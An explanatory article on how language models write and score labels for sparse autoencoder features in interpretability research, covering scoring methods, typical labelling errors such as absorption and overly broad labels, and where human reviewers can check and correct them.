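# Human review and correction of automatically generated feature labels in AI interpretability

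## How feature labels are made and used

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work on language models splits a model's internal activity into features, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a place name or an error in computer code. The full set of features obtained for one place in a model is called a dictionary, and it can hold thousands or millions of them. Because nobody can describe so many by hand, a language model writes a short natural-language description, or label, for each. In human review, a person checks these labels against evidence and corrects or rejects any that are wrong.

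### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its value rises on some inputs and stays near zero on others.

Looking for what a neuron's strongest inputs have in common usually fails to explain the neuron, because neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and no short description fits them.

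One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are present at any moment. The activations at a token can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each activation, and each concept is a direction in that space. A feature is a direction or unit that researchers treat as one thing to interpret. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

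### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns them from a large sample of a model's activations, by rewriting each list of activations as a combination of a few active features. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, write as follows:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec

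Here x is the list of activations at one token. The encoder multiplies x by a table of learned numbers, W_enc, adds an offset, b_enc, and then applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result, f, has one entry per feature, which measures how strongly that feature is active on the token. Each column of the decoder's table, W_dec, is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, then adds the results and a second offset to get x_hat, an approximation of x.

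Training balances keeping x_hat close to x against keeping most of f at zero. According to Kim and colleagues, typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on a given input. Newer designs produce the zeros differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest entries of f, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every entry below a learned threshold. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs for *Gemma Scope 2*.

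None of this involves words. The SAE yields numbered directions, and feature 4,117 has no name until a person or another model supplies one.

Researchers choose the number of features before training, and they have reasons to make it large. If superposition is real, the dictionary needs more features than the model has neurons at that point. A larger dictionary also draws finer distinctions. When Bricken and colleagues went from 512 features to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number specific to base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) rose from one to three to many more. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that rare concepts need even larger dictionaries. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. But about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were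 never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were.

Dictionaries for open models usually have fewer features. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features for Google's Gemma 3 models, covering every layer of every model size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In the documentation for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* release, the developers generally recommend widths of 64,000 and 256,000 features.

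### Why researchers gave up labelling by hand

Bricken and colleagues tried human judgement, which they trusted more than any metric they had. One team member, who did not know whether each item was a feature or a neuron, interpreted it and scored how well the interpretation held up across the full range from weak to strong activity. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. But the work was slow and covered only 162 features and neurons. At five minutes per feature, one person would need about 21,800 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work, to get through a dictionary of 262,144 features.

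Automatic labeling was used on neurons slightly before it was used on SAEs. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model. Most labels scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored 0.8 or better on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Polysemantic neurons were one likely reason, since a short phrase cannot cover several unrelated subjects.

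Five months later, Bricken and colleagues applied the same idea to SAE features. They gave Claude 2 as many as 49 passages per feature, including weak and random examples as well as the strongest ones. The resulting labels predicted feature activity much better than neuron labels predicted neuron activity.

### One feature's way through the pipeline

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) turned the method into an open-source pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. To see how it runs, suppose feature 4,117, in a dictionary of 16,384, is active on language about postponing things.

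The pipeline first collects activating examples, the passages on which the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues ran their models over a sample of 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. For feature 4,117, the examples might include "the match was postponed until Sunday" at a strength of 9, "they pushed the hearing back to March" at 7 and "let's take a rain check" at 3. Some features yield few or no examples. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% per layer were not active anywhere in the sample.

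A language model called the explainer then writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and showed it 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets marked the active tokens in each example, and a list of their activation strengths followed. The researchers instructed the explainer to describe the common pattern concisely, without listing alternatives. For feature 4,117, it might return "words and phrases about postponing an event". The explainer works only from the marked examples and listed strengths, without access to the model that contains the feature.

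A scorer then tests the label on other passages. The scorer is usually a second language model, or the same one in a fresh conversation, and it has the label but no record of the feature's true activity. Four scores are in common use:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts from the label how strongly the feature is active on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activity, which runs from -1 to 1, with chance at 0.
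- In detection, the scorer receives a mix of passages and picks out those on which, going by the label, the feature should be active. Chance is 0.5.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the scorer decides whether the label fits the marked tokens. Chance is again 0.5.
- For the embedding score, a small model converts the label and the passages into lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts are similar in meaning. The score is the probability that an activating passage lies closer to the label than a non-activating one does, so chance is 0.5.

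To score a label by fuzzing, the website Neuronpedia, which publishes features and their labels, draws 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activity, and 100 non-activating passages with marks on random tokens. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, the score is the average of the rate at which the scorer accepts the true marks and the rate at which it rejects the random ones. If the scorer accepts 90 of the 100 true cases for feature 4,117 and rejects 80 of the 100 false ones, the label scores 0.85. If it accepted every case, the two rates would be 1 and 0, and the label would score 0.5.

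Paulo and colleagues compared labels from several explainers with labels a person wrote and with random labels. The table gives the median scores and the researchers' estimates of what scoring cost. The human labels and all the simulation scores cover only 100 features.

| Score | Random label | Label by Llama 3.1 70B | Label by a person | Cost of scoring 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | -0.02 | 0.29 | 0.36 | $3,600 |
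| Detection | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.75 | $676 |
| Embedding | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.71 | $50 |

A typical label does far better than chance, but with a detection score of 0.74, the scorer still misclassifies about a quarter of the passages. The person did no better than the model on detection and fuzzing, and somewhat better on the other two. Two findings call for some caution about these numbers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) showed that choices such as the text sample affect scores more than the design of the SAE does. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a small scorer that never saw a label reached 83% of the score of one that did.

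After the label is scored, the developers can publish it. On Neuronpedia, each feature has its own page, which can include several labels. Feature 24,379 in a dictionary for GPT-2 Small has two, "numbers indicating points being scored in different contexts" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "instances of the word 'score'" from GPT-4o mini. A visitor who reads only these labels cannot tell whether the feature responds to the numbers or the word.

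Most people find a feature through its label. They type a word into a search box, such as the one on Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-1b* page, and get back the features whose labels match. Researchers also use labels to audit models, analyse data, train new labelling models and choose which features to steer. Steering means changing a feature's activity and observing how the output changes. Researchers also use labels to name the parts of attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another on a given prompt.

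### What labelling costs

The cost of labelling and scoring features fell quickly. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the research group where most of Paulo's team worked, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features, or 13 cents per feature. It put the cost of the new pipeline at $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $1,300 (less than a tenth of a cent per feature) with Llama 3.1. Most of the saving came from replacing simulation, which needs a prediction for every token, with detection and fuzzing, which need one answer per passage.

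By 2025, Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing labels cost $200 per million features. Their figure for detection, an automatic check that tests each label on 100 passages, comes to nearly $6,000 per million features, roughly thirty times as much. Neither figure includes the cost of human time.

### Where a person can enter

The pipeline can run from the text sample to the published page without anyone reading a label. Kim and colleagues object to this because language models then both write and evaluate the labels. A person can intervene at four points.

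A feature's label depends first on which examples the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples led the explainer to a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from the feature's whole range of activity gave a broader label that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples produced a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the broader sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Neither sampling method suits both features, but a person who reads the passages can see which sample shows the pattern.

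After the explainer writes a label, a reviewer can compare it with the activating examples and record a verdict. In Kim and colleagues' system, a reviewer can, for instance, mark a feature as well explained or as noisy (its examples share no coherent pattern).

Reviewers can also replace a label they find inadequate by writing a better one or generating a new one with a different explainer. Neuronpedia's feature pages have a button for the second option.

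Finally, someone can decide whether to approve a label for a particular use. This decision is separate from judging the label's wording because the stakes differ. The label "Words and phrases about postponing an event" for feature 4,117 may be good enough for a person browsing a dictionary of features, even if the feature doesn't activate on half the English phrases for postponement. But an auditor who relies on the feature to flag every postponed safety test needs to know about the phrases it misses.

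## What a label claims and how it can be wrong

A label is a hypothesis about a feature, and it can include up to three claims. For example, feature 4,117 is labeled "words and phrases about postponing an event". The first claim is that text about postponement activates the feature. Many readers will also take the label to mean that the feature, when active, makes the model more likely to write about postponement. Unless the label has a qualifier, they will assume that both claims hold for all kinds of input, from court filings to slang and from English to Polish.

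The explainer usually has evidence only for the claim about inputs, because it receives neither information about the feature's effect on the output nor passages where the feature was inactive. But people who use labels to steer a model rely on the claim about effects, and those who monitor conversations in many languages rely on the claim about range.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure the two ways the claim about inputs can fail. Precision is the share of the feature's activating passages that fit the label. Recall is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature.

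Suppose a corpus has 1,000 medical passages. A feature labelled "medical text" is active on 100 passages, and 95 of those are medical.

precision = 95 / 100 = 95%

recall = 95 / 1,000 = 9.5%

A reviewer who reads all 100 activating passages will think the label nearly perfect, since 95 of them are medical. The reviewer won't see the other 905 medical passages, because the list excludes passages on which the feature is inactive. Perhaps the 95 passages all mention drug doses, in which case "drug doses" would be a better label. Or perhaps nothing distinguishes them from the other 905, in which case the problem is the feature and no better label exists.

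Some researchers treat the label as the predictor and the feature's activity as the outcome, which swaps precision and recall. Under that convention, the same label has a precision of 9.5% and a recall of 95%, so anyone comparing papers has to check which convention each one uses.

### Labels that misdescribe the inputs

If the feature really responds to drug doses, the medical label is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents an explainer trained to write more exact labels, gives a real example. Neuronpedia's label for one feature described web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all. The feature responds to the programming language Dart, particularly to names such as "package:flutter" and "Zone". The old label was almost useless for predicting when the feature would be active, although it was not exactly false, since programmers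 do build web applications in Dart.

Broad labels also make it hard to tell features apart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 features from two small language models, each with a short label written by an expert. Given only its label, a feature's identity was still as uncertain as a choice among roughly seven features. The experts had added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of those notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "except", which suggests that they knew the short labels were incomplete.

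A label that is too narrow covers only part of what activates the feature. One example is the label about buffers that Paulo and colleagues widened to include "buff" and "Buffy". *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) lists a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" that is active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands. That sentence has little to do with preparing for emergencies, so something beyond the labelled concept must also activate the feature. Such errors lower precision, and a reviewer can find them by reading enough activating examples, especially weaker ones.

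Sometimes the explainer describes meaning or grammar when the examples share only a string of letters. In another case from *SAEExplainer*, the existing label was "third-person singular verbs", but sentences written to fit it failed to activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. This mistake may be harder to notice because a language model would plausibly need to represent a rule about verbs.

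A label can also make the reverse error, naming the right word but omitting the context. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature labeled "belt" that is active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten years' experience under one's belt. Kim and colleagues categorize missed surface patterns and missed context separately, because a new request to the explainer can target whichever one it overlooked.

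### Labels that are right about inputs and wrong about effects

An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, and its decoder determines what the feature contributes when active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat these as separate operations, reading and writing, either of which may be interpretable without the other. Activating examples provide evidence only about reading.

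Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model's output shifted towards war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature relates to trade wars and bidding wars. A label based on the inputs alone would accurately describe when the feature is active, but it would mislead someone who amplified the feature to get more business writing.

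To see how often this matters, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write labels from three sorts of evidence:

- activating examples, as in the standard pipeline;
- the tokens a feature's direction most promotes or suppresses, which they found by multiplying the direction by the table of numbers the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary;
- the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature on 32 random prompts.

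The researchers then ran two tests. In the input-based test, another language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The label passed if the feature's average activity was higher on the first five. In the output-based test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts, and did the same separately for two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the label, so random guessing would be right one time in three.

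For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to), labels from activating examples passed the output-based test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels from promoted tokens and 54.9% for labels from amplification. Activating examples did better on the input-based test, but only about 57% of their labels passed, a low rate given that a label only had to beat neutral sentences on average. When the explainer saw both activating examples and promoted tokens, 67% of its labels passed the input-based test, so evidence about outputs also improved the claim about inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their output-based test as fairly noisy, so the differences of a few points between methods deserve less weight than the gain from combining them.

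They also compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 features. In 41 cases the two labels were similar. In 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23 the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The researchers compared labels that had passed both tests, so most of the differences probably reflect a difference between what activates a feature and how it affects the output, more than explainer errors. One feature had the input-based label "References to political events and milestones", while its output-based label concerned days, weeks and months.

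Output-based labels also exist for features with no recorded activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never activated in Neuronpedia's sample of text and built prompts from the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features they tried, but only 9% of those in another part of the model.

Many features may have no accurate label in terms of output words. Liu and Deng checked whether the tokens that a feature promotes form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models met their criteria. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last. They set the thresholds by inspecting features themselves, so other thresholds could give different shares. Still, when they switched off a feature that met the criteria,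 the score of its top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparable features that did not. Some of the other features may affect which earlier words the model attends to, which a list of promoted words would not show.

### Defects that no rewording can repair

A better label would fix all the errors described so far. But some features do not correspond to any concept a person could name, or cover only part of one. Kim and colleagues separate these cases from explainer errors because they call for retraining the SAE or setting the feature aside.

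The best-documented defect is absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter, a convenient test because the right answer is easy to check. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6,510 appears to detect words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", which activates feature 1,085 instead.

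This happens because training pushes the SAE to keep few features active. An SAE could represent "short" with two active features, one for the word and one for the initial S. It can get the same result with one active feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the feature for "short" and leaving the general one inactive. The researchers confirmed that feature 1,085 had taken over representing the initial S in "short". Switching it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, and the effect vanished when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

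No brief label for feature 6,510 is accurate. "Words starting with S" is wrong about "short", and a full list of exceptions would seem arbitrary because the exceptions depend on which other features the SAE happened to learn. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested for it, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the dictionary size or the number of active features did not eliminate it. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

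Splitting a concept between features is not always harmful. The same team found one feature for words starting with a lower-case l and another for words starting with a capital L, and each can have a good label. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses sets to distinguish ordinary splitting from absorption. In ordinary splitting, several specific features with almost no overlap together cover what one broad feature would have covered. In absorption, the feature for a parent concept is inactive on part of a child concept that it should include. Kim and colleagues add a case where the boundary is arbitrary, such as when two features are active on different mathematical terms and no principle determines which terms belong to which feature. Each feature looks fine by itself, so a reviewer has to compare the two to see the fault.

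Other features are noisy or mix several concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trace some of this to the number of features an SAE may use at once. They simulated activations made from five known concepts, with two present at a time on average. An SAE that could use two features per input learned all five concepts exactly. When they started an SAE from this correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 features on average, training moved it away from that solution. Four of the features each picked up part of the fifth concept, which tended to occur alongside their own concepts.

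Training rewards this mixing because it reduces reconstruction error. In a larger simulation, where the SAE could use fewer than half the features it needed, the wrong dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. If concepts tend not to occur together, the SAE subtracts one from the other, so a feature for French poetry could include a negative component for Harry Potter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use allow too few active features. This conclusion is less certain than the simulation results because nobody knows the true concepts in a real model, so they had to use an indirect measure, the similarity between features' directions.

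### Several labels for one feature

When a feature has several clear meanings, an obvious solution is to list them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that does this automatically. PRISM collects 1,000 passages that strongly activate the feature and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model then writes a label for each group from its 20 strongest passages. The feature probably has one meaning if the five labels are similar, and several if they differ. Earlier work had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it separate labels for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

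To score a label, the researchers generated text about the labelled concept and measured how often it activated the feature more strongly than ordinary text did. Chance is 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for the single labels from OpenAI's 2023 method. But picking the best of five raises the score by itself. When the researchers assigned labels to neurons at random, the best of five still scored 0.65. PRISM's five labels also averaged 0.65 when assigned to the correct neurons. PRISM's gain is therefore real but smaller than the comparison with 0.64 suggests.

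For SAE features in Gemma 2, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 for labels made with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, which combines input and output evidence. PRISM always produces five labels, even for a feature with one meaning, and its labels for SAE features were more alike than its labels for neurons.

One member of the PRISM team also labelled the groups for six features without seeing the model's labels. The annotator's ratings of each feature's variety correlated closely with the automatic ratings, but the annotator tended to name concepts without their context, which the language model usually included. This suggests that people can make the "belt" kind of error too, though one annotator and six features are weak evidence.

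Whether it is a defect for a feature to have several meanings depends on how the feature is used. Puri and colleagues accept a feature with unrelated meanings as long as its label covers all of them. Such a label is accurate, but an auditor can't infer from the feature's activity which of the listed meanings is present.

### Separating bad labels from bad features

A reviewer cannot tell from a low score alone whether to rewrite the label or give up on the feature. FADE, the evaluation method from Puri and colleagues, helps by giving four scores instead of one.

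Clarity measures whether the label is exact enough to produce activating text. A language model writes passages from the label, and P is the probability that one of them activates the feature more strongly than a passage drawn at random from ordinary text. Clarity is |2P − 1|, which is 0 when the two kinds of passage are indistinguishable by activation and 1 when they separate completely. Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural passages, after a language model rates whether each one expresses the labelled concept. Purity uses the same ratings to measure precision, averaged over every activation threshold, so it falls if unrelated passages also activate the feature strongly.

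Faithfulness concerns the output. The researchers steer the feature at several strengths and count how often the labelled concept appears in the model's continuations:

faithfulness = (R_max − R_0) / (1 − R_0)

R_0 is the share of continuations containing the concept when the feature is off, and R_max is the highest share at any steering strength. If steering never raises the share, faithfulness is 0. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature off and 25% at the best strength, faithfulness is 0.15 / 0.90, or about 0.17.

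That is also the average that Neuronpedia's labels received in the smaller of two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The table compares Neuronpedia's labels with those that Puri and colleagues produced for the same dictionaries using revised prompts and differently prepared text.

| Measure | Neuronpedia labels, 16,000 features | Revised labels, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia labels, 65,000 features | Revised labels, 65,000 features |
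|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Responsiveness | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Purity | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Changing the labels without changing the dictionary raised the first three scores, so the original labels caused part of the shortfall. The revised labels' scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used FADE to tune their prompts. Faithfulness hardly changed. Steering may be weak for most of these features, or both sets of labels may describe the features' effects badly, since both came from activating examples. The faithfulness score also doesn't count cases where a feature suppresses a concept.

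The four scores together can indicate whether the label or the feature is at fault. The "belt" feature had high responsiveness and purity but low clarity, because natural passages that activated it did contain a belt, while new sentences about belts rarely used the expression. A reviewer should rewrite that label. Another feature reacted strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered both clarity and purity, so the feature itself is suspect.

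Another way to isolate the feature is to leave the label out of the test. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 activating examples of a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. This test would distinguish between the two explanations in the medical example. If the activating passages all mention drug doses, the new texts will too. The label is too broad if the feature is reliably active on these texts, but the feature itself has gaps if it is often inactive.

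In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the sampled features scored at least 0.9 for automatic interpretability, the usual test of a label. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they were inactive on at least half of the texts that should have activated them, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million. FADE's scores fell with size as well. Larger dictionaries offer finer distinctions, but their features seem to be less dependable and their labels less accurate.

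To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, the team showed people a mix of real activating examples, unrelated texts and generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, without telling them which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. This is good evidence for the method, at least for common features. The filters excluded rare features and those that need long contexts, which removed 79% of the million-feature dictionary.

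Tian and colleagues also tried adding the automatic label to the examples they gave the language model when requesting new texts. This made the texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general.

### The same sentence in another language or script

Sensitivity measures whether a feature also activates on other text like its examples. Those examples come mostly from well-represented languages, so the label's claim about range needs a separate test. Karne used Serbian for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so a sentence's script can change while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

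The study took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Claude wrote paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Karne ran the sentences and paraphrases through Gemma 3 27B and selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The two share no language, script or wording, so a feature active on both probably responds to meaning. A language model then discarded features whose Neuronpedia labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language, leaving only labels about content.

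The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic / Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

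At layer 53, features failed to activate on 7.3% of the English paraphrases and an average of 30.1% of the Serbian sentences. They missed Serbian sentences in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as those in Latin script. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The forms that features missed more often are probably rarer in training data, which may explain the difference, although the study did not test this directly. Smaller Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern of misses.

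The fourfold gap is probably an overestimate, because Karne chose features that were active on English and Russian versions, which gave those languages an advantage. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem and is the stronger result. The study also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so some features may have been active earlier in a sentence that counted as a miss.

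These numbers mostly measure the features rather than errors in their labels. The wording of a label affects the miss rate only through the filter that selects labels about content, and the results were much the same without the filter. Labels from two different explainers also gave nearly identical ratios between the scripts, 1.35 and 1.36 at layer 53. The feature for Olympic athletes would still have been inactive on the Cyrillic sentence if a better explainer had labeled it.

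The labels are still flawed because they omit the gap. In a hand check of 60 misses, the label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature's inactivity on the Serbian version was consistent with the label, but the label didn't explain why the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions. Karne did this check alone and could see which script each case involved, so the percentages are rough.

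A reviewer could make such a label accurate by adding a limit, such as "Olympic athletes, unreliable in Serbian Cyrillic". Writing that would require examples in several languages, which Karne suggests giving to explainers as well. An auditor who has to find the concept in Cyrillic text would still need another detector. The same dictionary may contain one, because a more general feature could be active where the specific one is not, but the study did not check for this.

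## What automatic scoring and revision can catch

The strongest argument for automation is coverage. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, using detection to test every label in a dictionary of 262,144 features would cost about $1,500, whereas a person would need more than ten years to interpret the same dictionary by hand.

Automatic tests can also gather evidence that a list of activating examples lacks. To check the "medical text" label, for example, a program can generate fifty new medical passages, run the model on them and count how many activate the feature. If few do, it can reword the label and repeat the test, as often as the budget allows.

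*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that doesn't need activating examples. The method inserts a feature's direction into a language model whose later layers have been trained to describe the feature in words. The trained model could also label features that were not in its training data, including features from separately trained dictionaries and, with a small added component, from other language models.

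How much this is worth depends on what a good score shows, and that depends largely on which passages are in the test.

### Random and close negatives

Detection and fuzzing need some passages on which the feature is inactive, known as negatives. Pipelines usually draw them at random from ordinary text.

Suppose a feature is active only on passages about cats, but the explainer labels it "animals". Cats appear in 0.5% of the corpus and other animals in 2%. The label is far too broad, because the feature is inactive on four in five passages about animals. A test with 100 activating passages and 100 random negatives will barely lower the label's score for this error. Every activating passage mentions an animal, so the scorer accepts all 100. On average, only two of the random negatives mention one, so the scorer rejects the other 98, and the label scores 0.99.

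More generally, if every activating passage fits the label and a share q of the negatives fits it too, a scorer that makes no mistakes gives

score = (1 + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1 − q/2

| Negatives in the test | Score for "animals" | Score for "cats" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random passages | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50 random passages, 50 about other animals | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 100 passages about other animals | 0.50 | 1.00 |

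Drawing more random passages does not help, because the expected score stays at 0.99. The test needs close negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature.

Random negatives do catch a label that fits most ordinary text. "Third-person singular verbs", the wrong label for the feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles, would fit nearly any passage of English prose, so q would be close to 1 and the score close to 0.5. Random negatives miss labels like "animals", which are much broader than the feature but still fit few passages in a random sample.

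Schulz and Fallows (2025) ran into this problem in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, using a feature they had made up to be active on every mammal in a set of texts. Their method starts from a mixture of possible one-word labels and adjusts it step by step until a language model using the label predicts the feature's activity as well as possible. The resulting label was "animal". The researchers had oversampled the tokens on which the feature was active, so animals other than mammals were rare in the data and misclassifying them added little to the prediction error. When they added many more of these animals, the method produced "mamm", the beginning of "mammal".

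In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use a similarity measure to find close negatives for the evaluation. This exposed biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad and to overlook features with several meanings.

The team also had the explainer write labels in a structured format with separate components instead of a single description, which suits a feature with two unrelated meanings. The explainer then refines the label repeatedly in a tree-based search, which can keep several competing revisions instead of only the latest, as a simple loop does. Both changes improved the labels.

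A drawback of close negatives is that a label can fail because of the feature itself. Feature 6,510 is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", so its label would do worse on a test that included "short", and no brief label could fix that. A fixed pass mark therefore makes little sense with close negatives. Comparing several candidate labels on the same set is more informative.

### Other ways a score can mislead

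The choice of activating passages can also bias a test. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from a feature's strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weakly activating ones. A test that uses only strong examples does not detect these misses. Researchers traditionally run simulation only on activating passages, although these make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a typical feature. Simulation scores therefore provide little evidence of whether a label would wrongly predict activity elsewhere.

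Detection and fuzzing have different weaknesses, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. A label can score well on detection without identifying the right token, because the scorer judges only whole passages, and it can score well on fuzzing by naming the right token but omitting the context that matters. The researchers also acknowledge that their scores don't account for label length and that the selection of non-activating examples needs work. Their explainer sees only 32 tokens at a time, so they expect it to produce poor labels for features that depend on longer contexts.

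Low scores can be hard to interpret, as a small 2026 experiment shows. It compared two ways of labelling 40 features from a dictionary for Gemma 3 27B. One gave the explainer each feature's five strongest examples. The other instead gave it descriptions of Gemma's activations on those examples, written by a model trained to put activations into words. The two sets of labels scored about the same, and both were close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

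The experimenter blamed this partly on sampling, since the labels came from the five strongest examples and the test used the sixth through fifteenth. One label was about Redbubble, a site that sells printed products. The feature's three strongest examples mention the site, but weaker ones include a software release note and an article about an Indian bandit.

The experimenter also suggested that features need different treatment depending on their type:

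- Input features follow from the tokens the model has just read.
- Output features are easiest to describe by the tokens that come next.
- Cross features make sense only when the explainer sees the text on both sides.
- Obscure features show no clear pattern and should go to a person.

This classification is plausible but untested. The experiment also had no random labels and no features of known meaning for comparison, so its results cannot show whether the labels, the features or the scoring was at fault. Typical labels in Paulo and colleagues' study scored well above chance on detection, so the near-chance results may be specific to this set-up.

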